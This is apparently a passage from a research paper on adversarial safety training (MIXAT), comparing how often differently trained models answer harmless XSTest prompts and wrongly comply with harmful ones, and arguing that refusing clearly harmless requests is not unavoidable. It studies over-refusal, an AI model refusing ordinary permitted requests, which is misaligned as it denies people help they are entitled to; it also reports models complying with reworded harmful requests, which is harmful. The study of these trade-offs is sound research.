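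The choice of training prompts may explain part of the unnecessary loss. In another run in *MIXAT*, every batch used reworded harmful requests instead of the original short commands. The resulting model answered 93.6% of XSTest and had a worst-case rate of 12.5%. Long rewordings look less like XSTest's short questions, so the model may have been less likely to confuse the two. However, a model trained with rewordings in 90% of batches answered only 53.6% of XSTest, and one trained with 80% answered 86.4%, so chance could account for much of the difference. The model trained without short commands also gave unwanted responses to 7.5% of plain harmful requests, while the standard version gave none.

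There is also no proof that the conflict is unavoidable for text, although there is one for points on a line when a permitted change can alter a point's label. Harmless and harmful requests are normally different texts, so a model could in principle answer the first kind and refuse the second. The exception is when people send the same request for different purposes. A parent and a poisoner might both ask which household products are dangerous to swallow, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. Some loss is unavoidable for such requests, but XSTest's requests are meant to be clearly harmless, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse every request in HarmBench.
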